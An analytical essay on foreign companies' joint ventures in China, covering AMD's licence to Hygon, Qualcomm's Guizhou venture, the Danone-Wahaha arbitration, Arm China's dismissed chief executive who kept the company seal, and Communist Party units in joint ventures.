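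Hygon says that it designs all its chips independently, but AMD's royalties suggest that it still relied partly on AMD's technology in 2023 and 2024. AMD earns royalties only on products developed from the technology it licensed, and they were worth about 4% of Hygon's revenue in each of those years. If the terms stayed the same and Hygon had been quickly replacing AMD's technology, that percentage should have fallen.

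Outsiders cannot tell how much of Zen remains in Hygon's newer processors. AMD said in 2019 that it had safeguards to stop anyone from using its technology to develop future generations. Hygon may have found a way around them, redesigned the protected parts or made only changes the licence allowed. The glossary of Hygon's annual report includes "3D V-Cache", AMD's name for a way of stacking memory on a processor. AMD announced that technology in 2021, after Hygon was added to the Entity List, so Hygon probably took the term from public material, and its use of the term is weak evidence of copying.

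Hygon also invested 4.6 billion yuan in its own research in 2025, more than twice AMD's original licence fee, and employed 2,766 research and technical staff. It grew partly because of Chinese demand for AI computing and partly because of a government policy of relying less on foreign technology. American restrictions made Hygon's work harder, but they may also have strengthened that policy and so helped the company find customers.

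The restrictions still matter most in manufacturing. Hygon designs chips but pays other companies to make and package them, and factories that depend on American technology may need a US licence to serve it. A company that has kept a processor design therefore still needs someone who can produce the chip. Hygon acknowledges that Chinese chip designers generally have less money than their international competitors and lag behind them in technology.

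In 2025, Hygon tried to absorb Sugon by issuing new shares to Sugon's shareholders. Both companies were already on the Entity List, so a merger would have brought few new American restrictions. They abandoned the plan on 10 December. In its record of an investor call that day, Hygon attributed the decision to the size of the deal, the number of parties involved and changes in the market since planning began. The companies said they would continue to cooperate.

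### Qualcomm's venture in Guizhou

Another American chip designer, Qualcomm, formed a server-chip venture called Huaxintong with the provincial government of Guizhou in January 2016, a month before the AMD deal. The province held 55% and Qualcomm 45%. Huaxintong adapted a Qualcomm processor that used the instruction set of Arm, a British company whose own Chinese venture later had a dispute over control. Huaxintong launched its chip in late 2018 and closed in 2019.

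Huaxintong was not on the Entity List. Qualcomm cut back its own server-chip business in 2018, which left the venture without an obvious successor to its first design. Arm also had much less server software than x86, so customers had less reason to buy the chip.

Hygon also lost its source of new designs in 2019, but it had a processor that could run its customers' existing software and the money to keep developing it. Keeping a foreign design was therefore not enough to sustain a business. But to stop a partner that was able to build on AMD's design, the Commerce Department would have had to act before AMD delivered it.

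## Danone and Wahaha: enforcing a joint venture contract

Danone, a French food company, fell out with its Chinese partner, the drinks maker Wahaha, over what their contract allowed, whereas AMD's cooperation with its Chinese partner ended because of decisions in the United States. Danone and Wahaha fought before arbitrators and courts in China and abroad from 2007 to 2009. On 30 September 2009, an arbitration tribunal in Stockholm found that Wahaha's founder, Zong Qinghou, had broken the contract. Danone agreed to sell its 51% stake the same day.

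### The 1996 agreement

The Hangzhou city government owned Wahaha Group when the partnership began in 1996, and Zong managed it. Danone invested through Jinjia, a Singapore company it set up with Peregrine, a Hong Kong investment firm. Jinjia took 51% of the venture, and Wahaha's side held the other 49%. *Danone v. Wahaha* (Dickinson, 2007), an analysis by a lawyer in Shanghai, reports that Danone and Peregrine shared Jinjia equally. Each therefore indirectly held 25.5% of the venture, and Wahaha Group regarded itself as the majority shareholder. Wahaha (2008) puts Peregrine's indirect share at 10% of the venture, which would have left Danone with 41%, still less than Wahaha's side.

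Peregrine went bankrupt in the Asian financial crisis, and in 1998 Danone bought its shares in Jinjia. This gave Danone control of 51% of the venture and the power to choose most of the board. Wahaha Group presumably had no vote on the sale, because the shares were in Jinjia rather than in the venture itself. Dickinson writes that Zong felt misled. Danone's *Fact sheet the dispute with Mr Zong Qinghou* (2007) states that the contract gave foreign shareholders a majority from the beginning. Both accounts can be true, because two investors had originally shared the foreign majority and Danone now held all of it.

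Danone made Zong chairman and left daily management to him, supervising the venture through the board. He filled management posts with relatives and people from Wahaha Group. The venture grew from five companies to 39, and by 2006 it earned 5% to 6% of Danone's global profits, according to *Match and Mismatch* (Krug and Rothlin, 2010). In the same period, Wahaha Group became a private company. Dickinson says Zong effectively controlled it, while FoodBev, a trade publication, describes him as an important minority shareholder.

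Wahaha Group's contribution to the venture was its trademark, appraised at 100 million yuan. Jinjia put in 500 million yuan in cash. But China's Trademark Office refused to transfer the trademark because it considered a state-owned company's well-known mark to be state property. The office refused only orally, and neither partner challenged the refusal in court within the two years allowed, according to the law review article *Danone v. Wahaha* (Bu 2011).

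In May 1999 the partners instead signed a licence that let Wahaha Group keep the trademark but gave the venture exclusive use of it. They wanted the licence to have the same effect as a sale. They feared that the Trademark Office would refuse it for that reason, so they registered only a shortened version. Because the office never saw the full text, Wahaha could later argue that the licence was an illegal way around the office's decision.

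### Companies outside the venture

The contract barred Zong and the Chinese shareholders from competing with the venture. According to Dickinson, in 2000 Zong and Wahaha Group began setting up companies that sold the same drinks under the same name. Danone counted 39 of these companies in 2007, the same number as in the venture. Offshore companies had invested in 28 of them and controlled 15, and Danone said Zong and his family owned the offshore companies. In 2006 the outside companies had assets of 5.6 billion yuan and profits of 1.04 billion yuan.

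According to Chinese press reports cited by Dickinson, the same sales staff sold both sets of products, and Zong divided the profits. Suppose an outside company made a profit of 10 yuan on a case of water that the venture would otherwise have sold. Danone would lose 5.10 yuan and Wahaha's side 4.90, while the outside company's owners gained the full 10. Shareholders on Wahaha's side who had no stake in the outside company could therefore lose too. Danone pointed out that only one of the 39 companies had any state-owned shares and that 22 had neither state nor employee shareholders. Danone was asking officials in Hangzhou and Beijing for help, so it had reason to stress this.

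Danone first tried to buy control of the outside companies. On 9 December 2006, its chairman, Franck Riboud, signed an agreement with Zong to bring them into the venture's system. Danone was to pay 4 billion yuan for a 51% stake, which valued the companies at about seven and a half times their annual profit. Zong soon rejected the agreement. He said that the other shareholders had not approved it and that Danone had forced him to sign, which Danone called absurd.

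### Wahaha's defence

Wahaha argued that the restriction was unfair because Danone competed with the venture too. Danone had bought into the Chinese drinks makers Robust, Huiyuan and Aquarius, and one of its directors on the venture's boards, Qin Peng, also chaired Robust. In a press release, Wahaha (2009) called Robust its biggest rival. Danone's investments were substantial, and it sold its 22.98% of Huiyuan for about €200 million (Danone, 2010). These investments make Zong's resentment easier to understand, but they would excuse his breach only if the contract had also barred Danone from competing or had made one promise depend on the other.

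Wahaha also said the outside factories were needed. The venture was short of capacity, and Zong wanted new production lines, but Danone preferred to hire outside processors. Wahaha said it built the factories in response and that the venture's own plants still ran at more than 100% of capacity. This could explain why the factories existed, but not why companies linked to Zong's family had to own so many of them.

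Wahaha's best argument was that Danone had known about the outside companies. Danone had placed a finance director at Wahaha's headquarters, and PricewaterhouseCoopers, the auditor Danone appointed, reported the transactions between the venture and those companies. In October 2005 the partners amended the licence. Wahaha said the amendment confirmed that Wahaha Group owned the trademark and allowed other companies set up by the group or its affiliates to use it. Even if that covered the family's companies, permission to use the trademark did not by itself give them permission to compete with the venture.

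### The Hangzhou arbitration

Danone began arbitration in Stockholm on 9 May 2007, as the joint venture contract required. In arbitration, private judges rather than a court decide the dispute. Wahaha Group responded in June by filing its own case with the Hangzhou Arbitration Commission, asking it to confirm that the trademark transfer agreement had ended.

The commission ruled for Wahaha in December 2007. It held that the agreement had ended on 6 December 1999, some months after the partners signed the licence. It also rejected Danone's demand that Wahaha complete the transfer, because the two-year period for claiming it had expired. *Court rules against Danone in Wahaha battle* (Merrett) reports two objections from Danone. Danone said that, according to the Trademark Office's legal papers, nobody had properly filed the transfer applications, so the office could not have rejected them.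 Danone also thought it inconsistent for the commission to hear Wahaha's 2007 request but dismiss Danone's as late.

The joint venture, whose litigation Danone controlled, then asked the commission for the trademarks registered abroad, whose transfer did not need the Chinese office's approval. The commission refused in September 2008 because the foreign trademarks were covered by the same agreement, which had already ended. Wahaha (2009) called this "one contract, two cases".

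Danone and the venture asked the Hangzhou Intermediate Court to cancel both rulings and lost in July 2008 and May 2009. In the second case, the court found that they had offered no facts to support their claim that the arbitrators had perverted the law. Danone said that the court had reviewed only procedure in the first case, according to ciplawyer.cn's *Wahaha gets latest laugh in trademark case ruling* (2008). If so, the court upheld the arbitrators' decision on who owned the trademark without deciding ownership itself.

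### Courts in China and abroad

Wahaha's side also sued Danone's directors. Company law barred directors from running a similar business without the shareholders' consent, and in June 2008 a court in Shenyang found that one of them, Qin Peng, had violated this rule. It ordered him to stop acting as a director of the Shenyang venture, hand over 200,000 yuan in income and pay another 200,000 yuan in compensation. A Guilin court had ruled against another Danone director in November 2007.

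Danone made similar claims against Zong in Xinjiang, Henan and Liaoning and lost all of them, although the same kind of complaint succeeded against Danone's directors. Bu sees local protectionism as a general problem in Chinese courts, and Danone said Zong had told local Wahaha companies to sue its directors. But most of the published details come from Wahaha's press releases, which leave out much of the courts' reasoning, so the different outcomes are only moderate evidence of bias.

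Danone had little more success in courts outside China. In June 2007 it filed a lawsuit in California against Zong's wife, his daughter Zong Fuli (also known as Kelly Zong), and companies linked to the family, including Hangzhou Hongsheng Beverage. The court dismissed the accusations in February 2009 and said the dispute should be settled in China. Danone's cases in France and Italy against bottling equipment makers that had supplied Wahaha also failed.

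Danone had more success, for about a year, against the offshore companies. In late 2007, courts in Samoa and the British Virgin Islands froze the companies' assets and put the accounting firm KPMG in charge of them, without the companies' lawyers present. KPMG then wrote to banks and companies in China, asking them to freeze assets and hand over accounts and company seals (seals later decided much of the dispute at Arm China). A court in Jiangsu ruled that these letters were illegal. In December 2008, the High Court of the British Virgin Islands cancelled the orders. According to Wahaha, it did so because Danone's lawyer had misled the court and concealed information.

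By April 2009, Wahaha claimed 21 wins and no losses in its dispute with Danone. That count included procedural rulings and cases against Wahaha's suppliers, so courts had considered the alleged breach itself fewer than 21 times. Danone also lost in California and the British Virgin Islands, so Chinese judges cannot be blamed for all of its losses.

### The Stockholm award

Foreign firms often choose arbitration in a third country because neither partner has a home advantage there, but the tribunal must rely on other institutions to carry out its decisions. In July 2008, before hearing the case, the tribunal declined to stop Wahaha from expanding the outside companies. It did see a real risk of irreparable harm, and it ordered Wahaha to give Danone free access to the venture's premises, which Danone had been unable to secure despite controlling the board. Wahaha considered the order a defeat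 for Danone, but Bu sees it as an attempt to balance both sides' interests and notes that it wasn't legally binding.

The final hearings took place in January 2009, and the three arbitrators issued their decision on 30 September. The Beijing Arbitration Commission (BAC) describes the decision as a confidential "partial arbitration award" of 294 pages. The tribunal found that Zong had breached the non-competition and confidentiality agreements. According to Bu, it ordered him to stop any unauthorised use of the venture's trademarks and to transfer them to the venture. It did not uphold the claim that he had defrauded the venture.

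Danone settled anyway. It would have needed a Chinese court to enforce the Stockholm award. The New York Convention, a 1958 treaty, requires national courts to enforce foreign awards unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The court responsible would have been in Hangzhou, where a court had already upheld the opposite ruling on the trademark.

PepsiCo had already found that Chinese courts could refuse to enforce a foreign arbitration award. In January 2005 a Stockholm tribunal let it end its trademark and supply contracts with a joint venture in Sichuan. A court in Chengdu refused to enforce the award because PepsiCo had not first held the consultations that the contract required, and China's Supreme People's Court approved the refusal.

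Even an enforced award might not have saved the partnership. A court can seize money or change the owner of a trademark, but it cannot easily make managers cooperate with a shareholder they distrust. Bu writes that the venture's staff stayed loyal to Zong throughout. Both countries' presidents had asked for an amicable solution, and in their joint statement (Danone, 2009) the companies credited both governments with supporting the settlement. The settlement ended all the legal proceedings, so nobody tested the award in a Chinese court.

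### The price of the 51%

Neither company published the price of Danone's stake. *Danone, Wahaha reach a settlement in beverage dispute* (Xiao, 2009) gives €300 million, or $438 million, citing the Chinese magazine Caijing. International Business Times' *Danone sells Wahaha venture stake, builds war chest* gives $437 million, citing a source briefed on the sale, and China Briefing's *Swedish Arbitration Court Rules in Favor of Danone* (2009) gives $450 million. Bu equates $450 million with €300 million, so these reports seem to give the same price converted at different exchange rates.

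That was about 3 billion yuan. Three years earlier, Danone had agreed to pay 4 billion for 51% of the outside companies, so it sold its majority in the original business for less than it would have paid for a majority in the competing companies. Wahaha says Danone asked for 50 billion yuan in talks that ended in April 2008, and later for about 20 billion.

Danone probably did not lose money overall, but it lost most of the future value of a successful business. Wahaha says Danone had received 3.55 billion yuan in profits by 2007. Adding the proceeds of the sale brings the total to about 6.5 billion, compared with the "more than 2.5 billion" that Danone said it had invested.

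### What failed

Dickinson blames Danone's absence from daily management more than the contract. He advises foreign owners to control the appointment of the general manager, because a board majority does not let them run a Chinese company. Events at Wahaha support this advice. After Zong resigned as chairman in June 2007, Danone chose its executive Emmanuel Faber to replace him. Wahaha said it would not accept Faber, according to *New twist in Danone's China row* (2007), a news report reposted on the blog International Management Accounting.

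But a resident manager would not have solved everything. If Wahaha is right about the auditors and the finance director, Danone already had people who could have told it about the outside companies. In that case, Danone's mistake would have been waiting to act until those companies were almost as large as Wahaha itself.

The non-competition clause seems to have been sound, since the Stockholm tribunal applied it. The missing approval did more damage. Danone went ahead without the asset the venture depended on, then accepted a licence it was afraid to show the authorities. This gave Wahaha a plausible argument under Chinese law and the Hangzhou arbitrators grounds to rule in Wahaha's favour. The courts made Danone's position worse, but a registered transfer would have made that position much stronger.

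Wahaha is unusual in some ways. Its most valuable asset was a brand, which only one side could own, whereas both partners in a technology venture can keep a copy of a design. Zong had founded the company and had a personal following that an appointed manager at a state-owned group would rarely have. Chinese courts have also become more willing to enforce foreign awards. Gowling WLG's *Is an NDA useful when doing business in China?* reports that a Shandong court recognised a 2017 Stockholm award against Luxi Chemical, a listed Chinese company, for breaching a confidentiality agreement over technology from Johnson Matthey Davy and Dow. Luxi owed about 749 million yuan. That award mainly concerned money and one planned plant, so it is easier to enforce than an award over control of a whole business.

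### The trademark since 2024

Zong died in 2024, and his daughter Zong Fuli took over Wahaha Group. She also controlled Hongsheng, the drinks company that Danone had sued in California. Wahaha Group asked many employees to end their contracts and sign new ones with Hongsheng, and some of them sued. National Business Daily (2026), a Chinese newspaper, counts more than 60 labour cases against the group in 2026 alone.

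Hongsheng came to make and sell Wahaha's drinks and to control most of its distributors, but the group still owned the trademark. Zong Fuli resigned as the group's chairman in September 2025. Lianhe Zaobao, a Singapore newspaper, reported that she kept 29.4% of the shares. That is normally too little to block even a resolution that needs a two-thirds majority. A state shareholder in the group would have good reason to keep the trademark in the group, because it would lose its share of the profits if the brand's sales moved to Hongsheng. Danone made much the same argument in 2007 about the outside companies.

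Because Hongsheng does not own the Wahaha name, it has tried to build its own brands. More than ten of its companies have changed their names, which World Journal (2026) describes as a move away from Wahaha. One new brand, KELLYONE, is on sale, but Yicai Global's *Wahaha Shuts Multiple Production Lines at Chinese Drinks Giant’s Main Base* (2026) reports that another, a sugar-free tea, has not gone into production. Danone never had the advantage of a rival that couldn't use the name, because Zong's outside companies could keep selling drinks as Wahaha.

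But the trademark has not brought the group stability. Xu Simin, who succeeded Zong Fuli as chairman, left in November 2026 without a named successor. The magazine Caijing reported that new rules on contract food production were an important reason for his resignation. A source told National Business Daily that it might instead be connected with an amended Trademark Law, in force from January 2027, but the newspaper notes that this has not been officially confirmed. In the same month, several production lines stopped at Wahaha's largest factory in Hangzhou, possibly because of raw material supply problems.

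## Arm China: a dismissed chief executive who kept control

The main foreign and Chinese shareholders of Arm China, a chip venture, agreed to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu, but he ran the company for almost two more years. He kept the company seal and remained the registered legal representative until the authorities in Shenzhen registered a successor in April 2022. In the Wahaha dispute, by contrast, Danone's opponent ran the business and also led the Chinese partner.

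### The 2018 sale

Arm is a British company that designs processors and licenses the designs to chipmakers for a fee and then a royalty on each chip. The Japanese group SoftBank bought it in 2016. In June 2018 Arm agreed to sell 51% of its Chinese subsidiary for $775.2 million and keep 49%. SoftBank Group's *Establishment of Joint Venture for China Business at Subsidiary Arm* (2018) puts China's share of Arm's revenue at about 20% and estimates that 95% of the advanced chips designed in China in 2017 used Arm's technology.

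Arm gave up its majority stake in Arm China partly to reassure customers. According to Caixin's *Self-Dealing Dispute Lies at Heart of Arm Ltd.’s Dustup with China CEO* (2020), Beijing had begun to require foreign technology companies to form local partnerships if they wanted contracts with government agencies and large state-owned firms. Arm's chief executive, Simon Segars, said that a Chinese venture would persuade customers that the technology was local and therefore safe.

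SoftBank withheld the buyers' names at their request. Inagaki, Massoudi and Ram's *SoftBank to Exit Arm China to Hou An Innovation Fund-led Consortium* identifies the lead buyer as a fund that Arm managed with Hopu, a Chinese private equity firm. The fund's investors included two Chinese state funds (China Investment Corporation and the Silk Road Fund) and Singapore's state investor, Temasek. Tan's (2018) *ARM Holdings Sells Majority Stake in China Chip Unit* also lists Arm itself as a backer of the fund, so the new majority owners were not purely Chinese.

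Arm sold most of the shares in the venture, but Caixin's sources said it was entitled to 90% of the venture's revenue from products developed outside China. That left 10% of that revenue to cover the venture's costs. Arm also had a claim to 49% of any profit.

SoftBank accepted at the time that it no longer controlled Arm China. It stopped treating the company as a subsidiary and recorded a gain of ¥161 billion, which SoftBank Group's *Recognition of Gain Relating to Loss of Control over Subsidiaries* (2018) attributes to the sale.

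### The allegations against Wu

Wu had run Arm's Chinese business since 2009 and became chairman and chief executive of the new venture. His relations with Arm's directors in Britain were poor because he often made operating decisions without their consent, and they worsened after November 2018, when the venture launched Zhouyi, an AI computing platform. Wu promoted it as Arm China's own design, but a source told Caixin that it was a heavily modified Arm product.

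In late 2019, whistleblowers told Arm that Wu had secretly set up an investment fund called Alphatecture, which bought shares in Chinese start-ups. One of these start-ups, the chip designer Bestechnic, also bought 25 million yuan of designs from Arm China in 2019. If Wu had given a customer like Bestechnic a discount of 5 million yuan, Arm would have lost 4.5 million and the venture 500,000, while his fund would have owned part of a company that had saved 5 million.

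ZDNet's *Arm’s fired China JV CEO refuses to leave*, citing the Financial Times, reports an allegation that Wu offered discounts to customers who invested in companies linked to Alphatecture. Arm and Hopu made a more general accusation in public, that he had failed to disclose conflicts of interest and had broken staff rules. Arm China, which Wu still ran, called the accusations groundless.

Arm investigated for about six months and suspended Wu on 1 June 2020. Three days later, Arm China's board voted seven to one to remove him. On 10 June, Arm announced that two vice presidents, Ken Phua and Phil Tang, would be interim co-chief executives. Within hours, a message on the venture's official WeChat account said Wu was still in charge. Arm China also claimed it had dismissed Tang in May, according to TechRadar's *Arm sacks China boss over secret Cayman Islands activity*.

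Wu argued that the board's vote was invalid because the meeting had not been properly convened. The venture told Yicai Global that he remained its legal representative, and stressed that it was an independent company under Chinese law. A lawyer quoted in the South China Morning Post's *UK chip firm Arm wrestles for control of Chinese joint venture* agreed that a foreign parent's terms do not bind a Chinese company. But the venture's own board had voted against Wu, with Hopu's support, so the foreign parent had not overruled a Chinese company.

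The complaint about procedure is harder to judge. *What happened to ARM China?* (CnTechPost, 2020) reports that Arm and Hopu said a Chinese law firm, Zhong Lun, had guided the meeting. But Wu was also the chairman, and if the articles of association left it to the chairman to call meetings, he had some basis for his objection. In that case, he could also have prevented the other directors from correcting the mistake by not calling another meeting.

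### Why seven votes were not enough

The shareholders and Wu held different sources of control in June 2020:

| Source of control | Who held it |
|---|---|
| Shares | Arm, 49%; the group led by Hopu, 51% |
| Board | Seven directors voted against Wu, one for him |
| Management | Wu |
| Technology | Arm, apart from three products the venture had developed |
| Authority to sign | Wu |

The board had voted to dismiss Wu, but banks, customers and officials deal with the legal representative named on the company register, so the board also had to remove his name from it. According to an article by a lawyer in China (Conventus Law, 2020), the board could not do so because the authorities required the company seal on the application, and Wu had the seal.

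The shareholders could try to cancel the old seal and have a new one made, but they would usually need the original business licence, which Wu also had. Otherwise they could sue him for the seal's return, which could take many months. Meanwhile, Wu could claim to represent the company in court. IoT World Today's *Arm Loses China* points out that when he sued Arm China over his dismissal, he was in effect both plaintiff and defendant.

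Delay helped Wu because he could use the company's resources. According to press reports collected in eeNews Analog's *ARM moves to regain control in China, clear path to IPO*, he controlled bank accounts holding hundreds of millions of dollars, paid his legal fees from them, and hired guards to keep Arm's executives and the directors out of the venture's offices. If so, the shareholders were paying for both sides of the dispute, because they owned the company whose money Wu spent.

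Wu could also influence the staff, whose jobs depended on him. Twelve employees signed a petition supporting him in June 2020, and a letter in April 2022 carried 430 names. But IoT World Today reports that people who challenged him lost their jobs, so the petition and letter are weak evidence of what the staff wanted.

The two main shareholders agreed on dismissing the chief executive and had already passed that decision, but they needed someone to enforce it against him. A casting vote, a buyout option or arbitration would not have helped much, because these resolve deadlocks between partners.

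A source close to Arm told Caixin that the directors voted to remove Wu although they knew he had the seal, and added, "Unfortunately, this is the reality in China." Conventus Law recommends that foreign owners without trusted local managers leave the seal with a law or accounting firm. An outside keeper could have stamped the application in June 2020, which would have removed Wu's main means of blocking it. Wu could still have signed contracts as legal representative until the register changed, so giving that role to someone other than the chief executive would also have helped.

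Under the 2023 Company Law, Wu could not have blocked the change by withholding his signature, but the board would still have had to recover or replace the seal.

### The registration in Shenzhen

In the summer of 2020, Arm said the venture's board was working with the government to resolve the dispute (Pan, *Power struggle at China joint venture of chip designer Arm continues*). The Shenzhen registration authority did not record Liu Renchen as legal representative and general manager until 28 April 2022. Liu was vice dean of a Tsinghua University research institute in the city. On 29 April, Arm announced that the board had unanimously appointed Liu and Eric Chen, a managing partner at SoftBank's investment unit, as co-chief executives (Arm, 2022).

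Arm told Tom's Hardware that the Shenzhen authorities also gave Liu a new seal and a new business licence. These let Liu open accounts, sign contracts and file documents in the company's name, and made Wu's old seal mostly useless.

Wu said that the board had held no such meeting and that the company had never applied for the change (Li, 2022, *Battle for Control of Arm’s China JV Rages On*). Arm replied that the process fully complied with Chinese law. Neither company explained how the application had succeeded without the seal, when the lack of it had blocked the change for almost two years. The authorities probably had some discretion, and used it in 2022 but not in 2020.

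One possible reason is that Arm had threatened to distance itself from the venture. On 28 March 2022, a month before the registration, Arm transferred its whole stake to another SoftBank company. eeNews Analog, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese authorities feared the venture would lose touch with Arm's new designs. The timing fits, but only one newspaper's account supports this explanation.

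Wu stayed for almost two years after his dismissal, even though China's sovereign wealth fund had invested in the group that wanted him gone. Either the fund's managers did not press the Shenzhen authorities very hard, or state ownership gave them less influence over local officials than foreign firms often assume.

Wu did not leave at once. Ye (2022) reported that on 5 May Arm China accused him on Weibo of refusing to hand over his duties and warned that it might sue anyone who used its other online accounts to spread false information. The new managers took over the offices that month. Wu and companies he controlled sued over the venture's governance, and by September 2023 they had lost every case the trial courts had decided, though they could still appeal.

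### The designs Arm kept

Throughout the dispute, Arm owned its processor designs and developed new ones outside China. In 2020 it had more than 6,000 employees and over 1,000 technologies, while Arm China had about 600 employees and three technologies of its own. Observers told Caixin that Hopu's group had little choice but to side with Arm, because the venture was still largely a sales office for Arm's products.

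But Arm could not easily use this advantage against Wu. The venture had the exclusive right to license Arm's designs to Chinese customers, so cutting it off would have cost Arm about a fifth of its revenue and left Chinese chipmakers without an authorised supplier. Arm accused Wu of blocking communication between those chipmakers and its own engineers, which suggests that customers were already suffering. AMD had much less income to lose by withholding its next processor design from Hygon, because it earned so little from the partnership.

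Although Arm kept the designs in Britain, some were still within Wu's reach. In its listing prospectus of September 2023, Arm told investors that the venture held or could access some of Arm's important intellectual property and customer data. The venture stored this material on its own computer systems, and Arm had only a limited ability to check how secure they were. Arm described this as a risk and did not report that anyone had misused the material.

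### What the dispute cost

SoftBank first tried to sell Arm to the American chip company Nvidia. The sale collapsed in February 2022. SoftBank blamed regulators, so the trouble in China was at most a secondary cause. SoftBank then wanted to list Arm on the stock market, which required audited accounts, and Wu's control of the venture made its finances hard to audit.

Transferring the stake to SoftBank helped with the listing. The Financial Times reported that Arm would no longer have to audit the venture once its stake fell below 10%. After the transfer, SoftBank's company held about 48% of Arm China, Hopu 35% and other Chinese parties 17%. Arm kept a non-voting 10% stake in SoftBank's company, which gave it an indirect interest of 4.8% in Arm China. But SoftBank still owned about 90% of Arm after the listing, so the transfer mostly moved the problem from one part of the SoftBank group to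 another.

The loss of revenue was probably modest. Arm acknowledged that the venture had paid late and had failed to provide timely and accurate information, but said the problems had not materially affected its operations. Annual figures from Stock Analysis' *Arm Holdings plc (LON:0ADF)* suggest some effect:

| Year to March | Revenue from China | Arm's total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $428 million | $2.03 billion |
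| 2022 | $476 million | $2.70 billion |
| 2023 | $657 million | $2.68 billion |

In the year to March 2022, with Wu in control, revenue from China grew by 11% while Arm's total revenue grew by 33%. The next year, after his removal, revenue from China grew by 38% while the total fell slightly. The dispute may have held back sales or payments, but Arm signs only a few large licences each quarter, and their timing could produce similar swings.

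Arm still did not control the venture after Wu was removed. SoftBank's company could appoint only a minority of the directors. Arm itself had no right to a board seat, although its chief executive, Rene Haas, sat on the board as SoftBank's appointee. The venture was Arm's largest customer and provided 24% of its revenue in the year to March 2023, up from 18% the year before. The venture's payments to Arm still depended on figures that the venture supplied, although Arm had the right to audit them.

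Arm told investors in 2023 that "neither we nor SoftBank Group control the operations of Arm China". Arm's *Form 20-F* (2025) repeats the warning, three years after Liu received the new seal.

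## Party organisations inside joint ventures

Arm China's board dismissed its chief executive but could not make him leave. Foreign partners in other joint ventures have worried that a Communist Party unit could limit the board's control by discussing decisions before the directors do. Most companies in China, including most foreign-owned ones, have a party organisation. Between 2015 and 2017, several state-owned groups asked their foreign partners to give these units a formal role in running their joint ventures.

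### What the law requires

A party organisation recruits members, collects their dues, passes on party announcements and arranges activities for staff. Wu and Wong trace party organisations in foreign firms to the 1990s. Article 18 of the Company Law, as revised in 2023, provides for one in every company, in line with the party's constitution. The company must supply the "necessary conditions" for its activities, such as a meeting room.

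Laband's *Fact Sheet*, a guide from the US-China Business Council (an association of American companies), states that the party constitution requires a party unit in any company with three or more party members. In a private company, the unit is supposed to see that the firm obeys the law and to oversee bodies such as the trade union. It has no vote and no right to a management post.

State-owned firms follow a stricter rule. Article 170 of the Company Law gives their party organisations "a leading role" and has them discuss major business matters. The party's Central Committee set out the details in December 2019 in the *Regulations on the Work of Grassroots Organizations of State-owned Enterprises*, published by Xinhua. A firm with at least 100 party members forms a party committee, usually of five to nine people. The committee must discuss the firm's strategy, restructuring, large investments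 and important internal rules before the board or the managers decide them. The firm must also write this sequence into its articles of association.

Under the regulations, one person usually serves as both party secretary and chair of the board, and committee members who sit on the board or in management must carry out the committee's decisions. The company pays for much of the party's work, generally budgeting the equivalent of 1% of the previous year's wages.

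It is not always clear whether a joint venture counts as a state-owned firm. The regulations apply in full where state capital has "absolute control", which normally means a majority. Firms that the state controls with a smaller stake adapt the regulations to their circumstances. Global Law Experts class a subsidiary as state-owned if a state firm holds more than 50% of it. By that test, FAW-Volkswagen is state-owned because FAW holds 60%. SAIC Volkswagen, which has equal shares, is state-owned only if the Chinese side controls it in practice.

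### The requests of 2015 to 2017

In 2015, the party began a campaign to strengthen its position in state-owned firms, which were taking in more private capital. Lin and Milhaupt (2021), in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling*, see the campaign partly as a way to keep control as outside owners arrived. In March 2017, the agency that holds the central government's shares in these firms circulated model clauses for their articles of association. The Bank of Finland's BOFIT bulletin *CPC tries to elevate its role in China's state-owned enterprises* (2017) cites a count of at least 32 Hong Kong-listed companies that had changed their articles since 2016.

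The notice of March 2017 addressed state-owned firms, but some of them made similar demands of their joint ventures. The oil company Sinopec was the most open about this. One of its officials told the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, that Sinopec had demanded that all its foreign partners write "party-building work" into their articles of association (Martina 2017, *In China, the Party's push for influence inside foreign firms stirs fears*, Reuters). The phrase can mean anything from recruitment to a role in decisions, so it does not show how much power Sinopec wanted. Stevenson (2018), in The New York Times, cites a foreign executive who told Sinopec that such a clause would cause major problems at head office. Neither report gives the number of partners that agreed.

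An executive told Martina that his company's Chinese partner wanted party staff in management, party expenses in the venture's budget, and one person as both chair and party secretary. The 2019 regulations later set out all three arrangements for state-owned firms. According to Laband, some partners of American companies wanted the party organisation to approve critical matters before they went to the board. That would give it more power than a right to discuss them, because it could also block them.

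In November 2017, the European Chamber publicly objected to giving party units a part in governing joint ventures. *Chamber stance on the governance of joint ventures* (2017) accepted the party's role in state-owned firms as a domestic matter, and party units in foreign firms as a legal duty. But the Chamber argued that giving those units a part in governance would undermine the board and deter European companies from forming new joint ventures.

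The German business delegation in China went further and warned on 24 November that German companies might leave. But The Diplomat's *Why German Companies Are Threatening to Retreat From China* (2017) reports that the delegation's statement concerned companies wholly owned by Germans, so it is evidence of party activity in foreign firms generally, not of pressure from a joint venture partner. Lothar Herrmann, who ran Siemens in China and chaired the German chamber's northern branch, took much the same position as the European Chamber. He accepted party cells but did not want companies to have to put party members in executive posts.

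The Chinese government told Reuters that party organisations did not interfere in the normal operations of joint ventures. It said that their activities "revolve around operations management" and that the organisations helped resolve internal disputes and develop talent. Foreign managers would probably regard some of this work as their own, so the statement was not very reassuring. The authorities never confirmed whether the central government had ordered the requests to joint ventures or whether the Chinese partners had acted on their own.

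### Whether foreign partners could refuse

Laband concluded that no law required a joint venture to give its party organisation decision-making power. Foreign directors could also block such a change under the old joint venture law's unanimity rule. Some American companies refused, and their partners settled for a sentence that repeated the existing duty under the Company Law.

Zeng Qinghong, chairman of the carmaker GAC, said that one foreign company, which he did not name, had threatened to leave its venture with GAC over the issue (Xie, 2017, *Don't panic! Party leadership is China's answer to West's corporate governance issues*). He thought that foreigners, particularly Europeans, did not understand how party leadership could improve a company's governance.

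Honda accepted an amendment at its venture with GAC, where a spokesman confirmed to Stevenson that the party had claimed a more assertive role. Honda's directors could have vetoed the amendment, and Honda could have left when the contract ran out. It instead renewed the venture in 2026, so it evidently found the clause tolerable.

The American engine maker Cummins had a more direct conflict when it tried to appoint a new manager at one of its Chinese businesses and the party refused. Its partner, the state-owned carmaker Dongfeng, then rewrote the venture's articles of association to give the party more power. This account comes from Hu Hongwei, the party's representative at the venture, who told the People's Daily that the American general manager had "begun to understand" the party's involvement. Hu had reason to present the episode as a success. Cummins declined to discuss the new articles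 and said the party's role had caused it no difficulties, but it also had reason to avoid a public quarrel with Dongfeng.

If Hu's account is right, Cummins's directors presumably agreed to the amendment, since Dongfeng could not lawfully have passed it over their objections. A foreign partner with a veto can refuse such a change, but refusing might damage the rest of the relationship.

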